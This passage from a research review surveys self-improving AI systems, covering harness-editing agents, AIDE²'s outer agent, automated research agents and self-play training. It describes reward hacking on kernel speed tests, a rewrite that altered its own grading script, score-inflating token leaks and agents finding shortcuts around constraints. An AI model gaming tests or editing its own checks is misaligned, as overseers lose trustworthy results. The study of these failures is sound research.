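The system first runs the agent on a set of tasks and labels each failure with what the test rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and what general weakness was involved. It then groups failures whose labels match exactly on all three. Two timeouts can therefore go into different groups if the agent repeated a failing command in one and spent too long exploring in the other.

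The model then reads these groups, along with behavior worth preserving, earlier edits and a list of the parts it may change. It is instructed to write several distinct proposals, each making the smallest change that addresses one weakness. Each proposal includes a note on the failure it targets, the part it changes, the expected effect and what might get worse.

For example, the model MiniMax M2.5 often finished tasks without producing the required file. It proposed an instruction to create a first version of the file as early as possible and improve it afterwards. When asked to count tokens in a dataset, the original agent explored the data and stopped without giving an answer. With the edited harness, it found the right data, wrote the answer to a file and read the file back. Another edit tells the agent to stop and change its approach after 50 tool calls.

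On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, three edits were kept for MiniMax M2.5 and four for Qwen3.5. The share of attempts that passed rose from 42.2% to 53.9% for MiniMax and from 18.0% to 36.7% for Qwen. Results improved for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, where GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0%.

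The filter compares each edited harness with the current one on two groups of tasks, and the proposer sees failures from only one group. The filter accepts an edit if at least one group's score rises and neither falls. Even an edit with no effect would pass more than a quarter of the time, because each group's score would stay level or rise by chance slightly more than half the time. The system then merges all the edits accepted in a round without applying the rule to the combination. The tasks hidden from the proposer also help decide which edits are kept, so the final scores on them are somewhat inflated.

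The different models proposed different edits, but each model read about its own failures, so the difference could come from the models' habits as proposers or from the evidence they read. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to write useful harness updates from its ability to benefit from them. In Self-Harness, the same model writes the updates and uses the updated harness. To compare proposers alone, researchers could give several models the same failure records from one agent and test all their edits on that agent.

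Self-Harness measured task success, not safety, and states that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter filter. Its main safety advantage is probably that a person can read a few short edits, each with a stated purpose, much more easily than a rewritten agent.

### AIDE²: an outer agent rewrites a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a machine learning model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version to raise its grade. The outer agent can change how the research agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits.

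The outer agent is a commercial product that Weco AI developed over two years, and the research agent starts as a simplified version of the same design. The outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agent on Gemini 3 Flash. In the main run, the outer agent never changes, unlike its counterpart in Hyperagents.

While it works, the research agent sees only a public score for its solutions. The system then grades the agent's final solution on private data, and accepts a rewrite of the agent only if the new version's average grade beats the best so far. In eight days, the outer agent made 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

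Many of the rejected rewrites used textbook ideas, such as island populations like AlphaEvolve's or a majority vote over the final answer. They most often changed how the agent searched or chose among solutions. About a quarter of the graded rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the public score, so testing on the private data blocked many changes that would have looked like improvements.

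The final agent alternates among five styles of drafting, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It also replaces its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on two benchmarks. Its gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to select it. On one of them, a set of programming-contest problems, it scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the original research agent and 1,511 for the human-built agent.

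Some of the accepted code had no effect. One rule penalizes solutions with unusually high scores, to avoid picking one that scored well by chance, but it never changes which solution comes first. The rule could not have raised the grade, so it must have been accepted with a useful change or because of a lucky grade. A harmful edit could also be accepted with a useful one. *RRSI* (2026), which presents another method for improving harnesses, notes that edits tested together share credit for the same measured gain. Its method gradually reduces the number of edits per candidate toward one so that it can judge them separately.

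Another accepted change repaired one task's private scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever a single case failed. The repair was harmless, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the rewrite also changed how part of its own filter behaved, so some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script.

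### Less reward hacking on new tasks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on tasks unlike those used for selection. Each agent wrote faster kernels and saw only how fast they ran in isolation. The researchers put these kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and program and averaged the results over three runs.

A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in the training program or kept less than half its speedup there.

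| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original research agent | 55% | 21 |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 combinations to 12 is fairly large, though the combinations are not fully independent because they can share kernels. The final agent and the human-built one differ by only three combinations, which is too few to conclude that the final agent is better.

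When a kernel fails in real use, the measure doesn't show whether the agent exploited the speed test or made a mistake. It also never counts a kernel that gains no speed in isolation, so an agent could lower its rate by producing fewer fast kernels. A fuller comparison would also report how many kernels each agent made faster in real training.

Srikanth and colleagues stress that the grade never measured reward hacking. Selection could still reduce it fairly directly, because an agent that tuned its solutions to the public score would tend to do worse on the private data. The proposer also added an instruction to every code-writing prompt, stating that private data would decide the final score and that robust solutions were preferable. The researchers suggest that changes like this may explain the fall in reward hacking, but they cannot tell which rewrites caused it.

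### Separating the proposer from selection

Testing the rejected rewrites as well would help. Let h be the reward hacking rate. For each accepted rewrite, the change from its parent splits into two parts:

h(accepted) − h(parent) = [h(all rewrites) − h(parent)] + [h(accepted) − h(all rewrites)]

Here h(all rewrites) is the average over every rewrite of that parent, including the accepted one. The first bracket is the contribution of the proposer, and the second is the contribution of selection.

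Suppose the parent's rate is 55% and the accepted rewrite's is 45%. If all the proposed rewrites average 54%, selection accounts for nine of the ten points, and the improvement might disappear with a different filter. If they average 46%, the proposer accounts for nine of the ten points, and most rewrites would be safer than their parent even if the system accepted them at random.

AIDE²'s main run has suitable data for this. The agent accepted at step 63 was the parent of the next 22 rewrites, and only the last of them survived. Running the kernel test on the rewrites that worked would estimate both parts for that step.

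Researchers can also vary the proposer and selection separately, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) does. Its system produces seven modified agents per round and combines their changes. Some test versions instead select one of the seven, using either a language model's judgment or scores on 30 tasks, which require 210 evaluations per round. Other versions change how the system writes the modifications, for example by leaving out the step in which it forms hypotheses. Testing the safety of all seven agents would show which of these choices affects safety.

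Srikanth and colleagues ran a comparison that changed only the proposer, using either the human-built agent or the research agent accepted at step 47 as the outer agent. Each outer agent started from the same research agent and made 50 rewrites under the same acceptance rule, in three separate runs. The average final grades were 0.782 with the human-built agent and 0.780 with the step 47 agent, and the runs varied too much to show which was better. The experiment compared only grades. Running the kernel test on the six final agents would be a first step toward learning whether the choice of proposer also affects how much reward hacking gets through.

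## Automated research agents: where their ideas come from

The agent that AIDE² rewrites is a research agent, a system that plans experiments, writes the code, runs it and uses the results to plan more. When the experiments are about training AI models, engineers can apply the successful results to the next model, which may then propose experiments of its own. This loop is slower than an agent editing its own harness and usually involves people, but it can change the model itself.

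### From a goal to an experiment

A person usually sets the goal, for example by supplying a dataset and a score to maximize. The agent reads some mix of the task description, published papers and its own earlier results. It then turns this material into a new attempt using an operator, a prompt or procedure that asks a language model for one kind of step.

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that Weco AI built before AIDE². The agent has three main operators. When drafting, it asks a language model for a short plan and a complete program that carries it out. When debugging, it supplies a broken program with its error messages and asks for a repair that keeps the same approach. When improving, it supplies a working program and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that it can measure the effect of that change alone.

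A fixed rule picks the operator. It drafts until the agent has enough starting programs, debugs a broken program for a limited number of attempts, and otherwise improves the best program so far. All the programs go into a tree that links each one to its parent. The next program is

new program = f(s, Σ(T))

where f is the operator, s is the program to work on, T is the tree, and Σ is a summary of it. The summary keeps scores, settings and debugging hints but not the full logs, so the proposer sees only part of its history.

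In one run, for example, a similar agent using OpenAI's o3 model had to detect several kinds of abuse in online comments. The model planned to fine-tune a language model with two established techniques that its earlier attempts had not used. The program crashed after 31 seconds because it used an option the language model did not support. The debugging operator removed the option, and the repaired program ran for two hours and scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

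The operators and the rule governing them make a large difference to an agent's performance. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of attempts with GPT-4o, according to OpenAI results that Jiang and colleagues cite. Two other agents using the same model won medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, comes up with its own research ideas and writes papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) includes the prompt for generating ideas, which tells a language model to act as an ambitious PhD student. The model reads a task description, the code for a working experiment and all the ideas it has already generated. It must then propose the next "impactful and creative" idea that it can feasibly test with that code. It explains how the idea differs from the earlier ones,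 rates its novelty from 1 to 10, and can revise it over several rounds.

The supplied code keeps the ideas close to an existing experiment. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removes this restriction. The model starts with broad research directions and hypotheses, as in a grant proposal, and can search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, while forming an idea.

The second version also carries out its ideas differently. *FML-bench* (2026) reports that the first version generated a batch of ideas and worked through them separately, so the results of one never influenced another. The second uses best-first tree search, which extends the most promising experiments first, and a journal written by a language model makes lessons from one branch available to the others.

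Most automated research agents check an idea's novelty before spending computing time on it. They search for similar papers and ask a language model whether any is too close. Ideas that fail this check are never tested. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) audited seven such checks. In one test, the researchers inserted a contribution from earlier work into each of 100 proposals that were otherwise worth keeping. The best existing check kept 76, while a new one that examines each claim separately kept 91.

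A novelty check cannot make a system's ideas original. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) ran only the idea-generating steps of several research systems. The steps from systems that also carry out their ideas produced the most feasible ideas, but The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ones. This may be partly because its original prompt included a request for feasible ideas.

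### Better operators or better search

A research agent may do badly because of its operators or because of the rule that chooses which program to work on. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separated their effects on 22 MLE-bench competitions, mainly using DeepSeek R1.

A team at Meta first kept AIDE's operators but replaced its rule of always improving the best program with evolution or Monte Carlo tree search, which also try to improve some programs that look worse. Neither gave an advantage. The team then kept AIDE's rule and changed the operators, and the share of attempts that won a medal rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search to the new operators raised it only to 47%.

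The new operators differ from AIDE's in several ways. When drafting or improving, the model sees only other attempts made from the same parent, which helps it avoid repeating them. The team also prompts the model to try simple solutions before more advanced ones and to reason more, and the added reasoning roughly doubled the text it generated. Because the team made these changes together, the experiment does not show which ones helped, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

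The agents often produced a better program than the one they submitted. They chose their final program by its validation score, but choosing by the hidden test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Those figures somewhat overstate the possible gain, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. *AIRA2* (2026), later work from Meta, attributes the apparent overfitting in earlier agents to noisy evaluation. It also replaces single-prompt operators with agents that can run and debug code before finishing an attempt.

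### How varied the first ideas are

Another Meta team measured the variety of ideas at the start of a run. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, recorded which model architectures an agent planned to use in its first five ideas. They then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use architecture i. Eight equally common architectures give an entropy of 3 bits, and sixteen give 4 bits.

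Across 11,000 runs with six language models, agents with more varied ideas, as measured by entropy, won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. However, the models formed two clusters, and the stronger models had more varied ideas, so general ability could explain part of the correlation.

Prompts affect the variety of ideas even when the model stays the same. With o3 as the model, decision trees and convolutional networks made up 70% of AIDE's first ideas, but with the operators from Toledo and colleagues, no architecture made up more than 21%.

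To test whether variety causes better results, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the parts of two agents' prompts that encourage variety and asked for similar ideas instead. The agents then used at most two architectures in their first ideas on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. Their medal rates, which had been 45.5% and 47.0%, both fell to 38.6%.

About half of this drop came from two text-processing competitions, in which the restricted agents kept trying to use the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The original agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety therefore helped partly because it made agents more likely to try something they could implement, and this benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding.

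*FML-bench* (2025) also found that broader exploration was associated with better results on several of its research problems. But using several agents does not guarantee variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models produce better individual ideas but add less and less variety.

### Ideas before and after testing

Language models can repeat themselves even when their earlier ideas are in the prompt. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language model research. Each prompt included ten relevant papers, six example ideas, the titles of all the ideas so far and a request to avoid repetition. The researchers then removed near-duplicates using a program that measures similarity of meaning, which left only about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200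 per topic.

The exact share depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting examples. But if one in 1,000 distinct ideas is a qualified improvement, a set of 4,000 distinct ideas would include at least one 98% of the time, and a set of 200 only 18% of the time.

A language model ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. In a blind review, 79 experts scored the top AI ideas and ideas by 49 human experts on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated the AI ideas more novel. Common complaints about the AI ideas included vague details, unsuitable datasets and missing comparisons with existing methods.

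A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas led to good research. Forty-three experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The AI ideas lost more than the human ones on every measure, as these figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) show:

| Measure | Change in score for AI ideas | Change in score for human ideas |
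|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before testing, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After testing, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The second gap is not statistically significant, so although the AI ideas lost their lead, the study does not show that the human ideas were better. A filter based on expert opinion would have overrated the AI ideas in particular, even though the same experts judged human ideas fairly consistently.

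A good idea helps only if the agent can implement it. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving agents extra ideas from people or AI did not consistently improve their results.

### Learning from results

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests ideas automatically. A language model writes ideas in plain language, a model turns them into code, and a computing cluster runs the code. The system had two tasks: to train a small language model to a target accuracy as quickly as possible, and to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model mathematics.

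The team first tried evolutionary search. In half the prompts at the start, they showed the proposer some ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. In the other half, they showed it random earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. In later rounds, they asked for more variants.

| Task | Baseline | Best result from search | Best human result |
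|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training speed (time to target) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student in a graduate class, and the human result for speed came from a public contest. In a test with GPT-5 on the speed task, search clearly beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

The models proposed different kinds of ideas, although they had the same goal and the same kind of feedback. On the mathematics task, 41% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas only changed settings, compared with 5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Sonnet found the best solution by discovering early that a simpler training objective worked well and then tuning it. When Sonnet wrote the code for its own mathematics ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it.

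The team then used reinforcement learning to train another proposer, Qwen3-30B, on the measured results of its ideas. An idea whose code failed received a reward of zero. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round did not trend upward. On the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round made one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard layer with another or averaging the model's weights over time. By round 68, that number had risen to 119.

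Failed code receives a reward of zero, which helps explain why the average could rise without better ideas. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and scores 0.50 when it does, while an ambitious one runs 30% of the time and scores 0.65. Their average rewards are about 0.48 and 0.20, so training favors the simple idea even though the ambitious one can score higher. In the experiment, if every idea that ran had only matched the unmodified baseline's score of 0.48, the average would still have risen from 0.253 to 0.343 as the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%.

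Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model's reasoning became shorter during training. They briefly tried rewarding longer output and penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gains in the first few rounds.

Early in development, some proposed changes to the attention mechanism also inflated their scores by leaking later tokens to the network, which could happen in ASI-Arch too. Si and colleagues therefore wrote a final test that predicts one token at a time. For the mathematics task, they put the scoring code in a file the system could not edit.

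### Choosing experiments

Newer models are much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. This largely separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

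The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so much of the recent progress has been in reaching good results sooner.

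The best experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognizing noise. They measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that mistakes noise for progress may base later proposals on changes that did nothing.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. The submissions tuned known methods, combined them or altered a component. None introduced a component absent from the published literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't introduce one either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned them and 8% altered a component. Combining known methods may be the best strategy when there is a clear score and limited computing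 time.

Many research problems have no clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but the older model's tests were often poor predictors of the real score.

### Who makes the proposals in laboratories

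AI agents already do a large amount of AI research and development inside leading laboratories, according to 2026 publications by Anthropic and OpenAI that Jaffe and Sherburn cite. This work can include writing code and running experiments, so the amount of it does not show how often the ideas came from AI.

Sakana AI says language models discovered and wrote DiscoPOP in 2024, a method for training models on preferences. A later system produced a new rule for dividing work among the parts of a large model. Agents that write and verify the code of their own underlying models are still a future phase in the company's plan. Sakana AI also says it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

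Agents that run a whole project can still choose poor directions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents used hundreds of GPU hours without technical trouble and produced some minor findings that reviewers considered relevant. But they did not substantively answer their research questions, because they committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient.

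### What agents choose to study

Most of these experiments do not show which topics an agent would choose for itself. TasteVal gives everyone the same problem. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues matched the topics of the human and AI ideas because they thought models and people might prefer different topics.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents more freedom. The agents generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five ways of organizing the work and five language models. Each agent started with five related papers, and most could search for others. All the prompts asked for novel ideas.

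The researchers represented the meaning of each idea and paper as a list of numbers and measured the distances between them. Within an area, the AI ideas were closer to one another (0.554 on average) than human papers were (0.599). The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those starting papers were (0.410). About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question. In computer science, the agents almost always kept the existing question.

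The experiment's design may partly explain this closeness. The models generated an average of about 19 ideas from each set of papers, so those ideas shared a starting point, while human authors who cite a paper may be working on something quite different. Four of the five models were also fairly small. But the strongest model, GPT-5.4, produced ideas that covered an even narrower range than the average, so the narrowness was not limited to small models.

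These studies do not measure how agents divide their effort between making AI more capable and making it safer, so the concern that they might neglect safety is an argument rather than a finding. Suppose a laboratory produces 80 correct results a month on capabilities and 20 on how to monitor its models. Agents then speed up the capabilities work tenfold, because it has clear scores, but the monitoring work only twofold, so the laboratory produces 800 results on capabilities and 40 on monitoring. Monitoring's share of the results has fallen from 20% to under 5%, and models may gain abilities faster than people learn to monitor them. Even a perfect filter that checks each result separately would not detect this shift, because each result is correct.

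Some of the evidence fits this argument. Qwen3-30B came to favor ideas that ran reliably, and hiding the score seemed to make models choose experiments less efficiently. The claim that safety research lacks clear scores is less certain, because some of it has them. For example, one of TasteVal's subjects is making models resist adversarial prompts. Agents that keep the questions they start with may also be easier to direct, since a laboratory could assign them more safety questions. The laboratory could detect a skew early by counting its agents' proposals by topic before filtering them.

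## Self-play: systems that generate their own opponents, tasks and training data

In self-play, a system proposes its own practice material, such as a game against its latest version, a puzzle or a page of training text, and a training procedure then changes the model's weights in response. When a research agent proposes experiments, by contrast, someone then decides what to build from the results. Ren and colleagues sort changes to a model's weights by where the training signal comes from: examples the model writes, its own judgments of its output, or experience in an environment.

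When a model proposes a puzzle to train on, the filter usually checks only that the puzzle is valid and the answer correct. Nobody tests how that one puzzle changes the weights, because that change is tiny and mixed with the effects of thousands of others. By contrast, a new instruction that an agent proposes for its harness can be tested directly, by comparing the agent with and without it.

### AlphaZero

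DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each legal move a and an estimate v of the final result. Choosing moves directly from these probabilities would only reproduce the network's current play, so AlphaZero uses them to guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible replies.

The search runs 800 simulations for each move. At every step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

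Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of trying move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. The move the network ranks highest has P = 0.5, 60 tries and an average result of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. Another move has P = 0.05, two tries and an average result of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 + 0.05 × 10/3, or about 0.47. The next simulation therefore follows the second move. If that move's results stay good, the search will eventually have tried it more often than the first.

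The share of tries that each move received, π(a), is usually a better guide than p(a). AlphaZero chooses its move from these shares and plays the game to the end, which gives a result z. It then trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a penalty on large weights. The network therefore learns to suggest the moves that the search preferred, and the next search starts from better suggestions. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, kept a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and trained one network continuously, so the only remaining check was the rules of the game.

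This loop can lose good moves. If the search never tries a move, its π is zero, and training pushes its probability down further. At the position where it is about to move, AlphaZero therefore adds noise:

P(a) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

The random numbers η(a) add up to 1 and are spread unevenly across the legal moves. For a move with p = 0.0001 and no noise, the second term of the score stays below 0.003 throughout the 800 simulations, so the search will probably ignore the move. If the noise gives it a share of 4%, P rises to about 0.01 and the term can reach 0.28. AlphaZero draws new noise for every move it plays, so over millions of games the search tries each unlikely move some of the time. Trying a bad move does little damage, because the search shifts to other moves after poor results.

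*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that AlphaZero scales this noise to the number of legal moves. A language model that generates questions has no list of legal questions to spread noise over, and no fixed rules for judging whether a question was good.

### Absolute Zero: writing tasks and solving them

SPIN, an early self-play method for language models, trained a model against its previous version. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), this provably converges to the distribution of the original training data, so the method stops producing improvements once the model's text matches that data. Newer systems have one role write tasks and another solve them.

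Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to both propose and solve tasks, without any human-written tasks. Each task comes from a short Python program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description.

For an output-prediction task, the proposer reads a few earlier tasks, picked at random, and an instruction to write something different. It then writes a program and an input for it. The program might, for example, search a list for neighboring numbers that add up to a target. The system runs the program twice and rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package on a banned list or gives different outputs on the two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer, so the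 proposer cannot supply a wrong one.

A valid task enters the archive even if it earns no reward, and later proposals can draw on it. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a function that returns its input unchanged.

The solver then attempts the task several times. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

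Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. If seven succeed, the reward is 0.125. If the solver always or never gets a task right, the reward is zero, because the solver can't learn from it.

The number of attempts is an ordinary budget setting, but it affects which tasks the proposer learns to write because it changes which difficulty earns the most reward. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the proposer's expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which peaks at about 0.65 when q is about 26%. With 100 attempts, the peak is at a q below 5%, because the solver will almost certainly succeed at least once even on a very hard task.

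As the solver improves, the proposer earns less reward for old kinds of task, so it has to generate harder ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same effect to train agents that answer questions by searching for information.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written tasks scored 1.8 points lower. The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice tasks were about code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

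Training the proposer contributed little of this gain, and less than showing it earlier tasks did. In tests on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer to write tasks, the average still reached 45.4. When they trained both roles but stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks, it reached only 43.8.

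### Software bugs and mathematics questions

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles, starting from real software projects. In the first role, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes two patches. One breaks the code, and the other removes or weakens tests to hide the damage. In the second role, the model sees what the second patch removed from the tests and has to repair the code.

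A bug counts as valid only if tests that used to pass now fail and the second patch hides some of these failures. Undoing the changes to any one file must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file's changes contribute to the bug. Before the model attempts a repair, the system deletes the project's version history so that the model can't look up the original code there. Before scoring the repair, the system restores the original tests, so the model can't improve its score by altering them.

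The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also beat the same model trained on human-written bug descriptions and tests. Here too, rewarding the proposer for difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei, Sun and colleagues suspect that a solve rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

Instructions mattered more. When asked only to introduce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. It wrote more useful bugs when told to delete substantial pieces of code or reverse past changes to the project.

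Both systems can check answers by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works without that check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.

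The three rewards favor different tasks. For comparison, this table assumes eight attempts in each system and leaves out R-Zero's penalty for similarity:

| Successful attempts (for R-Zero, answers matching the label) | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | Cannot happen |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

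R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by about 6.5 points over three rounds. With an untrained Challenger, the gain was only about 2.4 points, so training the proposer helped more in R-Zero than in the other two systems.

### When generator and solver share a mistake

A majority vote corrects occasional errors but reinforces frequent ones. Suppose a Solver answers a question correctly 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. The mistake wins the vote about 75% of the time with 11 answers and about 98% of the time with 101, so adding votes makes the label less reliable.

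R-Zero's other safeguards do not prevent this. If six of ten answers contain the mistake, the question passes the difficulty filter and earns the Challenger a reward of 0.8 out of 1 before any penalty. Training then rewards the Solver for making the mistake more often.

Huang and colleagues tracked label accuracy by having another model, Gemini, answer the questions. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles:

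| Round | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

When GPT-4o judged a different sample, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Part of the fall occurred because the questions became harder, as intended, and so harder to label. The version with one model had worse labels in every round, and its score declined from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

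The decline probably had causes besides wrong labels. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training each model only on its own output may also have made that output less varied or amplified the model's biases.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme failure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict program outputs, much as in Absolute Zero, but switched off the check that each program runs and gives the same output twice. They rewarded some solvers for correct answers and others for agreement, where if k of 16 answers matched, each of those answers earned k/16. Before this training, the model was about 14% accurate.

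| Solver's reward | How the proposer's reward judged the solver | Accuracy with the check | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | By the real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | By the real output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | By the proposer's own answer | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the check, the solvers rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer nearly every time. They didn't recover, because the training method compares answers to the same question, and identical answers provide no training signal. The solver rewarded for correct answers failed because its training data filled up with programs whose printed output could vary between runs, so there was no stable correct answer to learn.

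The last two rows differ only in the proposer's reward. Without the check, the run whose proposer was judged by real outputs collapsed faster. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this to that proposer's cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer. With the check, both runs reached 67%, so a strict check removed the difference between the two proposers, at least for accuracy in a small model. The experiment did not measure safety.

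When the filter let through 5% of the invalid tasks, the average gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions hardly changed. When it let through 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%, but an average that included other kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

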